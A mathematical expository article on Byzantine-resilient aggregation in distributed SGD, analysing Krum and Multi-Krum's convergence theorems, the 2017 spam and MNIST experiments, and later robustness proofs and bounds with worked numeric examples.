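For 20 workers and f = 6, this is 30dσ² instead of 208dσ². The factor is √30, or about 5.5, and the extra term for M raises it to 7.0, which is less than half of the original η of 14.4. For every f of at least 2, the sum of the two terms is at most the original η, so Proposition 1 holds as Blanchard and colleagues stated it. For f = 1, the same reasoning works with seven or more workers. It does not settle the cases of five and six workers, where the factor with the extra term is the safe one to use.

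### The convergence theorem

A rule that is right on average in each round should lead training to a useful result. Blanchard and colleagues make this precise in Proposition 2, which has five assumptions. ∇Q(x) is the true gradient at the parameters x, and σ(x) is the noise level at x.

- The cost Q is never negative and has continuous derivatives up to the third order.
- The step sizes γₜ add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. The choice γₜ = 1/t satisfies both.
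- Honest updates have mean ∇Q(x), and for r = 2, 3 and 4 their r-th moments are at most a constant plus a multiple of ‖x‖ʳ.
- There is one fixed angle α below 90° for which η·√d·σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖·sin α at every x.
- Beyond some distance from the origin, the gradient keeps a minimum length and makes an angle of at most β with x itself, where α + β is less than 90°.

Under these assumptions, the gradients ∇Q(xₜ) converge to zero with probability 1.

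The assumption about distant points keeps the parameters bounded. Far from the origin, the gradient points roughly outwards, so a step against it moves the parameters back towards the origin. Attackers can turn the expected step by up to α, but it still leads back because α + β is less than 90°. This part of the proof needs a limit on the angle between Krum's expected output and the gradient. Blanchard and colleagues write that their analysis relies only on (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, but that definition alone does not limit the angle. A vector with a very long sideways component can satisfy the direction condition while pointing almost at a right angle to g. The proof works for Krum because its expected output lies in the ball, which does limit the angle.

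Once the parameters stay in a bounded region, the moments of the updates stay bounded too, and the expected change in cost in one round is at most

−γₜ·(1 − sin α)·‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² + C·γₜ²

for some constant C. Summed over all rounds, the terms with γₜ² stay finite. The cost cannot fall below zero, so the sum of γₜ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² must be finite as well. The step sizes themselves add up to infinity, and the gradient therefore cannot remain above any fixed positive length. A similar argument shows that the length of the gradient converges, which rules out repeated flare-ups.

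### Noise that does not vanish

The fourth assumption is the most demanding. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the inequality holds there only if σ is also zero, which means that all mini-batches give the same gradient. This can happen when a model fits every training example perfectly, because the gradient on each example is then zero. Otherwise, the gradients on individual examples differ even at the minimum, and only their average is zero.

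*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* calls this inequality the variance-to-norm condition and describes it as the only verifiable condition in the literature that guarantees (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. The paper studies honest workers who add random noise to their gradients so that the server cannot infer individual training examples. The noise has the same variance in every round, but the true gradient becomes arbitrarily small near a minimum, so no aggregation rule can meet the condition, however small the rule's constant, and the existing convergence theorems do not apply. A note at the head of the paper now calls the 2017 definition "restrictive" and refers readers to an analysis based on a more general one.

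Blanchard and colleagues were aware of this difficulty and say that Proposition 2 should be read as meaning that the parameters almost surely reach a basin where ‖∇Q‖ is at most η·√d·σ. The gradient is long enough for the guarantee to hold outside the basin, but inside it the Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice, as several later attacks do. The proposition itself does not include this claim, because its assumptions exclude noise that persists where the gradient vanishes.

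Later papers supplied formal versions. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* requires the condition only at points where the gradient is longer than some threshold ρ. If the noise has the same strength everywhere, ρ = η·√d·σ is large enough. With step sizes of 1/√t, the paper proves that the smallest expected squared gradient length in the first T rounds is at most the larger of ρ² and a term that shrinks like (log T)/√T. The bound applies to the best of those rounds, which may not be the last, and an operator who cannot measure the true gradient doesn't know which round it was.

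Xie and colleagues obtained a result about the average round in *Phocas*, and they use no angles. Suppose a rule's output has a mean squared distance of at most Δ from the true gradient, and let the gradient change by at most L times the distance the parameters move. For a constant step size γ of at most 1/L, the average of the expected squared gradient lengths over T rounds is at most

2·(Q(x₀) − Q*)/(γT) + Δ,

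where Q(x₀) is the cost at the start and Q* its minimum. The first part disappears as training goes on, and Δ remains. For Krum with 20 workers and f = 6, their bound is Δ = 444·dσ², so in the long run the gradient has a root-mean-square length of at most about 21 times the noise.

The size of such a region depends on the noise. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the noise had a length of 10 and the true gradient a length of 1. The 2017 factor of 14.4 makes the region all points with a gradient of length 144 or less, so the model starts inside it and the theorem does not guarantee any progress. A batch 100 times larger reduces the limit to 14.4, which is still above the true gradient's length of 1. The batch must be more than 20,800 times larger to bring the limit below 1.

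### A small gradient and a good model

A reviewer of Blanchard and colleagues' paper asked how much larger Krum's learning error could be than averaging's, and whether the difference was bounded. The convergence theorem gives no such bound, because it limits the size of the gradient, not the loss or the number of wrong predictions.

Whether a short gradient means a low cost depends on the shape of the cost surface. For a model with one parameter and the cost Q(x) = x²/2, the gradient is x. If σ = 0.1 and η = 14.4, the region where the gradient's length is at most ησ = 1.44 consists of all x within 1.44 of the minimum, and the cost there is at most about 1.04. If the surface is a thousand times flatter, with Q(x) = x²/2,000, the gradient is x/1,000. The region then extends 1,440 on either side of the minimum, and the cost inside it can be as high as about 1,040.

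A neural network's loss surface also has many points where the gradient is zero. Some are poor local minima, and others are saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Blanchard and colleagues remark that even without attackers it is generally hopeless to prove that training on such a surface reaches a local minimum, so they aimed only to prove that it reaches a flat region. But attackers may influence which flat region the model ends up in, and the theorem holds even if that region is a bad one. *AGGREGATHOR*, a paper on a system for training with robust aggregation, describes the resilience of most such rules as weak because they ensure convergence to some state, but Byzantine workers may heavily influence which one.

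## Multi-Krum and the 2017 experiments on spam and digits

The convergence theorem does not bound the number of training rounds, and Krum uses little of the work done in each round. The server collects an update from every worker, applies one and discards the rest, most of which are honest. With 20 workers and mini-batches of three examples, the workers process 60 examples per round, but the model learns from only three of them.

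El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) quantify this loss in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*. They define a rule's slowdown as the number of steps that averaging needs divided by the number that the rule needs. For Krum with n workers, the slowdown can be as low as 1/n when no worker is Byzantine. Training with 20 workers could then take 20 times as many rounds as with averaging, so it would be no faster than training with one worker.

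That is the extreme case, in which noise is the main obstacle to progress. Averaging helps little if each update already points almost exactly along the true gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention several reports that noise can even speed up learning, since a step in a slightly wrong direction can carry the model out of a poor local minimum.

### Averaging the best-scored updates

Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum, but averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead of returning only the best one. With m = 1 it is Krum, and with m = n it is the plain average.

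In the seven-worker example, the honest workers sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and both attackers sent −5. Sorted by score, the updates are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and then the two attackers' −5s. The choice of m gives these results:

| m | Updates in the average | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 5 | all five honest updates | 1.08 |
| 6 | all five honest updates and one −5 | 0.07 |
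| 7 | everything | −0.66 |

With m = 5, the output equals the honest average. With m = 3, it is 0.18 away from it, while Krum's output is 0.08 away. The three best-scored updates are neighbours on the number line and all lie below 1.08, so their errors don't cancel.

Averaging works better when the model has many parameters and the noise is spread over many of them. The noise vectors of two honest workers are then almost perpendicular, so all honest updates are about equally far from one another. Their scores are nearly equal and depend little on the direction of each update's error. The average of m honest updates therefore has a variance of roughly dσ²/m, as if the server had picked them at random. In the earlier example with a million parameters and noise of length 10, averaging 14 updates reduces that length to about 2.7.

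### Picking repeatedly or scoring once

Multi-Krum can refer to two procedures. In their March 2017 preprint, Blanchard and colleagues describe m-Krum, in which the server picks an update with Krum, removes it from the list, and repeats this with the remaining updates until it has m updates to average. In the version now in general use, the server computes the scores once and selects the m updates with the lowest scores.

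Repetition requires more honest workers, because the list shrinks with every pick while the number of attackers on it may stay the same. The seven-worker example shows what can go wrong with m = 3. The server first picks 1.0. Six updates remain, each with two neighbours, and 0.9 wins with a score of 0.10. Now there are five updates left, each with a single neighbour. The two attackers at −5 are each other's neighbour and score 0, so the third pick is −5. The output is

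(1.0 + 0.9 − 5)/3 = −1.03,

a step in the wrong direction, whereas scoring once gave 0.90.

The preprint therefore requires n − m to be greater than 2f + 2. With 20 workers and f = 6, the server may pick at most five updates. The condition is stricter by one than its argument requires, because the server makes its last pick from n − m + 1 updates, not n − m. As written, it rules out m = 1 for seven workers and f = 2, although m = 1 is the same as Krum, which works there.

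Blanchard and colleagues note that repeating Krum m times multiplies the computation by m. A server can avoid most of this extra work by storing the distances from the first pass, since removing an update does not change the distances between the others. They mention scoring the updates only once as an alternative, but leave open whether it is resilient. The conference paper later that year used this alternative in its experiments, although proofs of its resilience came only afterwards.

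*CoSIFL* (2025), a paper on secure federated learning, still describes the repeated version of Multi-Krum, in which the server selects clients until fewer than twice the number of malicious clients remain. With 20 clients and f = 6, the server would pick nine. If it used Krum's scores, it would make the last two picks from lists of 13 and 12 updates, scoring each update on its five nearest neighbours in the first list and four in the second. Six attackers who all sent the same vector would score 0 on both lists, so the server would pick one of them each time, however far that vector was from the other updates. Scoring the updates only once avoids this problem. Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, from an open-source federated learning library, computes each score over the n − f − 2 nearest updates and takes m as a separate setting.

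### How many updates to average

A larger m reduces the noise but makes it easier for a Byzantine update to enter the average. For Krum to choose a Byzantine update, its score must be at least as low as the best honest update's. With m = n − f, it only has to be as low as the worst honest update's. Attackers can therefore displace honest updates on the edge of the cluster, which have high scores.

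Suppose both attackers in the seven-worker example send 0.3. Their updates each score 0 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, much worse than the 0.09 of the update 1.0, but better than the 0.70 of the honest update 1.5. With m = 5, the server averages 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 and one 0.3, which gives 0.84. The attackers lower the result both by adding a low value and by displacing the highest honest one. The plain average of all seven updates, 0.86, is slightly closer to the honest average.

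If both attackers send 1.4, they get the lowest scores, and Krum's output comes entirely from them. A larger m helps by reducing their share of the average to two-thirds with m = 3 and two-fifths with m = 5.

| Both attackers send | m = 1 (Krum) | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 7 (plain average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 | −0.66 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.17 |

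The honest average is 1.08 in every row, and no value of m comes closest to it in all three. The plain average does well against the two mild attacks but has no protection against the first. An attacker who sent −5,000 instead of −5 would lower the plain average to about −1,428 but leave the results for m = 1, 3 and 5 unchanged.

Sources differ on the upper limit for m. The conference paper allows any m from 1 to n. In *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, a patent application first filed in November 2017, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) describe m as a way to trade convergence speed against resilience and claim n − f as one setting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use n − f − 2 in their algorithm. Payberah (2020) also gives n − f − 2 as the maximum in the lecture slides *Roubust Learning*, but notes on the same slide that m = n corresponds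 to averaging. In the seven-worker example, n − f is 5 and n − f − 2 is 3.

The two settings differ little in speed when there are many workers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate Multi-Krum's slowdown at about m/n. With 20 workers and f = 6, training would take about 1.4 times as many rounds as averaging if m = 14, and about 1.7 times as many if m = 12. Krum could take 20 times as many.

The patent application also claims a random mixture, in which the server averages all updates with probability p in each round and otherwise uses Krum. Because p falls as training goes on, averaging would mostly help the early rounds, when mistakes are easiest to undo. But in any round that uses the average, a single Byzantine worker can move the parameters anywhere. Multi-Krum with a moderate m speeds up training without giving attackers this control.

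### A spam filter with workers that send noise

The 2017 conference paper tested these rules by simulating a server and its workers on small classification tasks. The first task used spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by features such as how often certain words occur. Twenty workers trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to recognize spam. In one run all workers were honest, and in the other 33% were Byzantine. Each honest worker computed its gradient on a mini-batch of three emails. The Byzantine workers sent random vectors whose coordinates were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 200.

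Without attackers, averaging reduced the error faster than Krum. With 33% Byzantine workers, averaging did not converge, while Krum performed as if there were no attackers.

Averaging fails here because the attackers' noise is so large. Six attackers among 20 workers add a random error with a standard deviation of 200 × √6/20, or about 24, to every coordinate of the average. Krum can easily reject the attackers' vectors because they have a typical length of 200·√d and lie far from the honest updates. The attackers draw their vectors independently, so these also lie far from one another and can't form a tight group. The experiment confirms that Krum removes gross outliers, but it provides little evidence about attackers who try to resemble honest workers.

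Two of the three conference reviewers of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues commented on Krum's weaker results without attackers. One found that Krum "lags far behind simple averaging" when there are no attackers and shows its strength only once a third of the workers are Byzantine. The reviewer argued that averaging would remain highly competitive at realistic failure rates. This reviewer still voted against the paper after the authors' reply, and could not think of an application that both needed so much data and had so many Byzantine machines.

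The complaint about speed was fair, but the experiment does not support the threshold of one-third. It compared only 0% with 33% Byzantine workers, and averaging has no safe rate in between. The paper's first lemma proves that a single Byzantine worker can set the average to any value. Even a worker that isn't targeting a particular value does damage, since one among 20 that sends this noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 to every coordinate. An operator who expects one bad machine therefore has a reason to give up plain averaging, though not necessarily for Krum.

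Another reviewer asked why the honest workers used mini-batches of three and thought the number arbitrary. The batch size affects the comparison a good deal, because averaging 20 honest updates uses 60 emails per step, while Krum uses only three. An update based on three emails is noisy, so the lack of averaging puts Krum at a greater disadvantage here than it would with larger batches.

### Larger mini-batches

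The next experiment measured how much of the lost speed larger batches can recover. It trained the same general type of neural network on spambase and on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Either none or 45% of the workers were Byzantine. This time the Byzantine workers were what the paper calls omniscient, meaning that each one computed the gradient on the entire data set, reversed it and scaled it to a large length.

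These vectors do more damage to an average than random noise because they all point in the worst direction. If 45% of the workers send −c times the true gradient g and the rest send g itself, the average is (0.55 − 0.45c)·g, which points the wrong way once c exceeds about 1.2. Krum again avoids the attackers' vectors because their large length puts them far from the other workers' gradients.

Blanchard and colleagues plotted the error at round 500 against the size of the mini-batch. Averaging had the lowest error when there were no attackers but failed when there were. Once the batch reached 20 examples, Krum with 45% Byzantine workers was as accurate as averaging with none. Increasing the batch from three examples to 20 takes about seven times as much computation per worker.

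If this experiment also used 20 workers, nine of them were Byzantine, one more than the condition n > 2f + 2 allows. Krum's success would still not be surprising, because when n = 2f + 2, f identical Byzantine updates far from the honest ones are one too few for Krum to select any of them.

Reviewers objected to the comparison on two grounds, the first of which was timing. One reviewer of Blanchard and colleagues pointed out that round 500 is early in training. Even with a batch of 100, the 50,000 examples processed by then are less than one pass through the training set, and the accuracies were not yet very good for the task. The reviewer counted one worker's examples, which is appropriate for Krum because each step uses one worker's batch. The objection applies mainly to MNIST, because on spambase a batch of 20 takes one worker through the data more than twice in 500 rounds.

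An early comparison also favours Krum, because the true gradient is still large compared with the noise. Later in training, a server that uses only one update has more trouble making progress. The result at round 500 therefore shows that Krum can keep up at the start, but not whether it reaches the same final accuracy.

The second objection was that the data sets were too small to need distributed learning. One reviewer called them "single-machine" data sets and suggested using a deep convolutional network (a type commonly used for images) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Another noted that a single workstation with a graphics card could train on millions of examples without a protocol like Krum. The published paper refers to supplementary runs with a convolutional network, which showed a similar pattern.

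Later researchers followed the suggestion to use CIFAR-10. In 2025, Shahul and Harshan tested on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST with 30 users, ten of them Byzantine. The attackers added noise to their updates or rescaled them, and also distorted the information the server used to compute distances. Plain averaging performed poorly, the original Krum did better, and their modified Krum did best. Their server selects eight updates per round, so their rule is closer to Multi-Krum with m = 8 than to the original Krum. CIFAR-10 is a harder task than MNIST but has only 50,000 training images, so this experiment doesn't resolve the objection about size.

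The reviewer who doubted that anyone would need Krum also thought its setting was becoming less relevant, believing that deep networks required splitting the network itself across machines rather than the mini-batches. Developers of large models now do both, and dividing the data remains useful at very large scale, as in Covenant-72B.

### Multi-Krum with m = n − f

The last experiment in the 2017 paper used the spam filter again to compare Multi-Krum with averaging. Blanchard and colleagues set m to n − f, so the server averaged as many updates as there were honest workers. Multi-Krum with 33% Byzantine workers reduced the error about as fast as averaging did with none.

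Multi-Krum was the paper's best answer to the complaint about speed, and it required no larger batches. The result is expected when attackers send huge random vectors, because their scores are far higher than any honest score. The n − f updates with the lowest scores are then exactly the honest ones, and the server applies their average. The remaining difference from averaging without attackers is that about 13 honest workers contribute instead of 20.

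A reviewer called m = n − f "a strongly omniscient choice", since the server cannot know how many workers are Byzantine, and asked for results with other values of m. Krum already has this problem because it uses f to set the number of neighbours, but a wrong guess does more harm in Multi-Krum. If the actual number of attackers, q, exceeds f, only n − q updates are honest, so a server that averages n − f updates must include at least q − f Byzantine ones, whatever their scores.

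The earlier example with three attackers among seven workers shows the difference. The honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, the attackers send −100, −100 and −24, and the server has set f = 2. Krum still returns 1.0. Multi-Krum with m = 5 has only four honest updates available, so it adds −24 and returns

(0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 24)/5 = −4.02.

With m = n − f − 2 = 3, Multi-Krum returns 0.90. Averaging two fewer updates can exclude up to two attackers the operator did not expect, as long as the scores still rank the honest updates first. An operator who is unsure of f has a good reason to choose m below n − f, and loses little speed by doing so.

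The 2017 paper did not include the curve for different values of m that the reviewer wanted. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues calculated worst-case error bounds for every m from 1 to n − f. Their upper bound is constant for small m and then falls, which favours large values. But it assumes that at most f workers are Byzantine, so it does not address the reviewer's concern that the operator may get f wrong.

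### Krum and Multi-Krum in recent tests

The 2017 experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, the attacks were crude, and all honest workers drew from the same data. Multi-Krum has nevertheless kept its advantage over Krum in newer comparisons. Bareilles and colleagues cite three papers from 2025: *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning*, *FedGreed* and *SpectralKrum*. They report that Multi-Krum did better in both robustness and speed in all three. Each paper proposes a new method of its own, so its authors had little to gain from favouring either of the older rules. Bareilles and colleagues add that some researchers now test Multi-Krum but not Krum.

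The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, an undated project on GitHub, gives a rough idea of the size of the difference. It tests several rules against attacks on MNIST and ranks the rules by their lowest final accuracy.

| Rule | Lowest final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bulyan | 95.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 93.8% |
| Krum | 90.9% |
| Plain averaging | 9.8% |

Bulyan selects updates by repeatedly applying a rule such as Krum, then discards extreme values in each coordinate. Averaging did no better than guessing among the ten digits. All four rules had their lowest accuracy under the Gaussian attack from the 2017 paper.

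Multi-Krum makes about a third fewer errors than Krum in this ranking. The figures come from the last round, so they suggest that Krum's disadvantage can persist to the end of training, a question the comparison at round 500 left open. An informal project with one small data set is weak evidence for the exact size of the gap, but the comparisons that Bareilles and colleagues cite agree on its direction.

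Multi-Krum is still a standard baseline for new defences. *LiBRA* (2026), a paper on selecting clients in federated learning, tested Multi-Krum in three settings against four types of attack, including small pixel patterns and false labels. With Multi-Krum, accuracy on clean inputs was about 77 to 89%, and the attacks succeeded in about 5 to 16% of cases. A modified version, Multi-Krum-Lite, raised clean accuracy from about 77% to about 81% in the two harder settings.

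## The proofs that Multi-Krum is robust, 2017 to 2026

Multi-Krum became the usual choice in experiments before anyone had proved that a server can safely score the updates once and average the best ones. The version in the 2017 preprint instead runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time, so Krum's guarantee should carry over as long as enough updates remain.

Three later papers claim that Multi-Krum is resilient when run in a single pass. An appendix to *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) contains a theorem on one-pass Multi-Krum with the original scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version whose scores count one more neighbour. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues, using the same version, announced "the first proof that MultiKrum is a robust aggregation rule".

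| Result | Procedure | Neighbours in a score | Largest m | Largest m for n = 20, f = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 preprint | repeated picks | n − f − 2 at the first pick | n − 2f − 3 | 5 |
| *AGGREGATHOR* | one pass | n − f − 2 | n − f − 2 | 12 |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | one pass | n − f − 1 | n − f | 14 |
| Bareilles and colleagues | one pass | n − f − 1 | n − f | 14 |

### The 2019 theorem

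The theorem in *AGGREGATHOR* states that one-pass Multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient for n ≥ 2f + 3 and every m up to n − f − 2. The 2017 convergence theorem would then apply to one-pass Multi-Krum under the same assumptions.

Krum's expected output lies in a ball around the true gradient, and an average of several points in a ball stays in the ball. The theorem would therefore follow from a bound on the expected value of each selected update, from the best-scored to rank m. The appendix repeats the 2017 calculation only for the selected update with the worst score, which leaves several gaps.

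The calculation starts from the distance between Multi-Krum's output and the average of this update's honest neighbours. A later line replaces the output with the update itself, although the output may lie much farther from that average. Suppose both attackers in the seven-worker example send 1.4 and m = 3. The server selects 1.4, 1.4 and 1.0, of which 1.0 has the worst score. Its neighbours 0.9, 0.8 and 1.2 average 0.97. The update 1.0 is 0.03 away from that average, but the server's output of 1.27 is 0.30 away.

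When the worst-scored selected update is Byzantine, the proof also assumes that no honest update has a lower score. This holds for the single update Krum selects, which has the lowest score, but need not hold for the others Multi-Krum selects. If both attackers send 0.65, each scores 0.085, while the honest updates 0.8 and 0.9 score 0.055 and 0.0825. With m = 3, the server averages 0.8, 0.9 and one 0.65, and the Byzantine update has a higher score than the two honest ones.

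The proof also uses m for both the number of updates in the average and the number of neighbours in a score, which are equal only when m = n − f − 2. For n = 20, f = 6 and m = 12, the constant in the statement is 10.9, while the last line of the proof gives the 2017 value of η, 14.4. Finally, the proof begins with the 2017 proof's unsupported inequality, which requires the average of the honest neighbours to have mean g.

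The theorem may still be true despite these gaps, and the later bounds do imply its conclusion.

### A bound by the diameter of the honest updates

Farhadkhani and colleagues dropped the assumptions about noise and asked how far a rule's output can lie from the average of the honest updates, whatever vectors the workers send. The diameter D of the honest updates is the distance between the two that are farthest apart. A rule satisfies their condition with coefficient λ if its output is always within λ·D of the honest average. When all honest workers send the same vector, D is zero and the rule must return that vector.

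Their version of Multi-Krum, with the extra neighbour, works whenever n is greater than 2f. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the server selects a Byzantine update B, and m is at most n − f. There are n − f honest updates, so the server must have left out at least one of them. The score of B is no higher than the score of that honest update, which is at most (n − f)·D².
2. The score of B includes its squared distances to at least n − 2f honest updates. The nearest of these is therefore at a distance of at most √((n − f)/(n − 2f))·D.
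3. Every other honest update lies within D of that nearest one. So B is at most (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)))·D away from any honest update.

With 20 workers and f = 6, the factor in the last step is 2.32. Selected honest updates are also within 2.32 diameters of the honest average, since honest updates lie within one diameter, D, of one another. The average of the selected updates is therefore within the same distance of the honest average, whatever m is.

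The bound improves for larger m because the two averages have members in common. With m = 14, at most six of the selected updates are Byzantine, so at least eight updates appear in both averages and cancel out. That leaves six pairs of updates, each at most 2.32·D apart, and the averages differ by at most

(6/14) × 2.32·D = 1.00·D.

In general, the factor 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) is multiplied by (n − m)/(n − f) once m exceeds f. In the same setting, no rule can have a λ below f/(n − f) = 0.43, and minimum diameter averaging has a λ of at most 0.86. Multi-Krum's guarantee of 1.00 is close to that, and its server does not have to compare 38,760 groups of 14 updates in every round, as minimum diameter averaging requires.

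The summary table in the 2022 paper lists Krum, with its coefficient of 2.32, but not Multi-Krum, whose result appears in an appendix. The paper's main theorem shows that any rule with a finite λ lets training converge when honest workers send running averages of their gradients, known as momentum.

### The robustness coefficient κ*

The diameter is a crude measure of spread. If 89 honest workers send 0 and one sends 1, the diameter is 1, although the updates hardly differ. Their variance, the mean squared distance from their average, is about 0.011, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.1.

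Allouah and colleagues therefore replaced the diameter with the variance. Let h be the average of the honest updates, v their variance and F the rule's output. They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if ‖F − h‖² is at most κ·v for all input vectors and every choice of n − f honest workers. A rule that meets this condition with κ = 6 also meets it with κ = 7, so the definition does not assign a single number to each rule.

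Bareilles and colleagues take the smallest value that works and call it the robustness coefficient:

κ* = sup ‖F − h‖² / v.

The supremum covers all inputs and all groups of n − f workers that might be the honest ones, except cases where all honest updates are equal. A rule is robust if κ* is finite. The plain average has an infinite κ*, because one attacker can move it any distance while v stays the same.

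Any one example gives a lower bound on κ*. In the seven-worker example, the honest average is 1.08 and the variance is 0.0616. When both attackers send 1.4, the original Krum returns 1.4, so the ratio is 0.32²/0.0616 = 1.66. Krum's κ* for seven workers and f = 2 is therefore at least 1.66.

No rule can reduce κ* to zero when f is at least 1. Suppose 14 of 20 workers send 0 and six send 1, with f = 6. If the six are Byzantine, all honest updates are 0 and a robust rule must return 0. But the six may instead be honest, with the attackers among the 14 workers that sent 0. The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so it must return 0 in both. In the second case, the honest average is 6/14 = 0.43 and the variance is 0.245, so the squared error is 0.75 times the variance. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to prove that κ* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule.

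### The 2026 proof

The proof by Bareilles and colleagues uses a score s(x), the average squared distance from x to the n − f nearest updates, including x itself. Averaging instead of summing does not change the ranking.

The first step shows that the selected updates have low scores. The server takes the m lowest scores, and m is at most n − f, so their average is no higher than the average score of the n − f honest updates. Each honest update's score uses its nearest n − f updates, so it cannot exceed the mean squared distance from that update to the honest group. Averaged over all honest updates, this distance is exactly 2v. Hence the selected scores average at most 2v, whatever the attackers send. Attackers can lower the scores by sending vectors close to honest ones.

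The second step shows that any update with a low score lies close to the honest average. Of the n − f updates nearest to x, at least n − 2f are honest. They are close to x because its score is low, and close to h because the squared distances from all honest updates to h add up to only (n − f)·v. In the best form of the inequality,

‖x − h‖ ≤ √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · (√s(x) + √v).

Combining the two steps, the mean squared distance from the selected updates to h is at most

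(n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√2 + 1)² · v.

The average of the selected updates cannot be farther from h than this, by Jensen's inequality. So for every m from 1 to n − f,

κ* ≤ 5.83 · (n − f)/(n − 2f).

The argument is the same whoever sent the selected updates. It differs little from the proof that Allouah and colleagues gave for Krum in 2023, which yields 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). They also compare the selected update's score, which is the lowest, with the average honest score. Replacing the lowest score with the average of the m lowest extends the proof to Multi-Krum. Choosing better weights when splitting the distance from x to h into two parts lowers the constant from 6 to 5.83, a reduction of less than 3%.

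This bound does not depend on m, so it gives no reason to prefer Multi-Krum. A second bound does. At most f of the selected updates are Byzantine, and the proof applies the inequality from the second step only to those. The selected honest updates need no such inequality, because their squared distances to h cannot add up to more than (n − f)·v. For m = n − f, the result is

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )².

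With 100 workers and f = 10, the better of the two bounds stays at 6.56 up to m = 38 and then falls to 2.62 at m = 90. With 20 workers and f = 6, it stays at 10.2 up to m = 11 and then falls to 7.8 at m = 14. If very few workers are Byzantine, the bound starts to fall when m is about 17% of n.

### Examples that mislead the selection

Upper bounds may be far above the true value of κ*, so Bareilles and colleagues also construct bad cases. For Krum, they use two clusters. Of 100 workers, 49 honest ones send 1 and 41 honest ones send 0. The ten attackers also send 0, so that cluster has 51 workers.

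Each score covers the 90 nearest updates. For an update of 0, these are the 51 zeros and 39 ones, so the squared distances add up to 39. For an update of 1, they are the 49 ones and 41 zeros, with a sum of 41. Krum returns 0, although most honest workers sent 1. The honest average is 49/90 = 0.544 and the variance 0.248, so the ratio is 0.296/0.248 = 1.20. For any even n, the same construction gives

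κ* ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2).

For odd n, the bound is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1).

The 2026 example raises the lower bound for Krum from 1 to 1.20. The paper's comparison table gives the earlier bound as f/(n − 2f), here 0.125, but Allouah and colleagues had already proved the bound of 1 with a similar example. In it, 45 honest workers send −1, while another 45 and the ten attackers send 1. Krum returns 1, the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1, so κ* is at least 1.

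Averaging a moderate number of updates does not help in the two-cluster example. All 51 zeros have lower scores than any 1, so Multi-Krum returns 0 for every m up to 51, and its κ* is at least 1.20 for all these values. The server includes ones only if it averages more than half of the updates.

In the bad case for Multi-Krum with m = n − f, ten honest workers send −1, 80 send 0, and the ten attackers send 0.999. The attackers' updates are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so they score slightly better. The server averages the zeros and the attackers' updates and gets about 0.11, while the honest average is about −0.11. The attackers add ten values on one side and displace ten honest values on the other, which doubles the error. The ratio is 0.5, or 4f/(n − 2f) in general, and the construction requires n to be greater than 3f.

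### Whether Multi-Krum is provably better than Krum

| Rule, with n = 100 and f = 10 | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |

Both of Multi-Krum's bounds are lower than Krum's, but the ranges overlap, so Krum's true value could still be the lower of the two. For example, it could be 1.5 while Multi-Krum's is 2.5. The 2026 bounds allow this ordering for every n and every f of at least 1, because Multi-Krum's upper bound is always above n/(n − 2f) and Krum's lower bound is always below it.

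The upper bound for Multi-Krum is too loose when f is small. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain average of honest updates, so its error is zero, but the bound is 1. The proof adds up the selected honest updates' distances from h without using the fact that most of these updates also make up h.

The cancellation from the 2022 proof corrects this. With m = n − f, updates that are both honest and selected have the same weight in both averages. The difference between the averages then comes only from the selected Byzantine updates, at most f of them, and an equal number of honest updates that the server left out. Measured from h, the sum of the omitted honest updates has a length of at most √(f(n − f)·v). The two steps of the 2026 proof limit the sum of the Byzantine ones to

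√((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · ( √(2f(n − f)·v) + f·√v ).

Adding the two lengths, dividing by n − f and squaring gives

κ* ≤ ( √(f/(n − f)) + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · ( √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) ) )².

With 100 workers and f = 10, the new upper bound for Multi-Krum with m = 90 is 0.90, below Krum's lower bound of 1.20. Multi-Krum therefore has a strictly smaller worst-case error than Krum in this setting, relative to the variance. The same holds for 100 workers with every f from 1 to 12, and for 20 workers with f = 1 or 2. With 20 workers and f = 6, the new upper bound is 5.98 and Krum's lower bound is 1.80, so these bounds do not show which rule has the smaller worst-case error.

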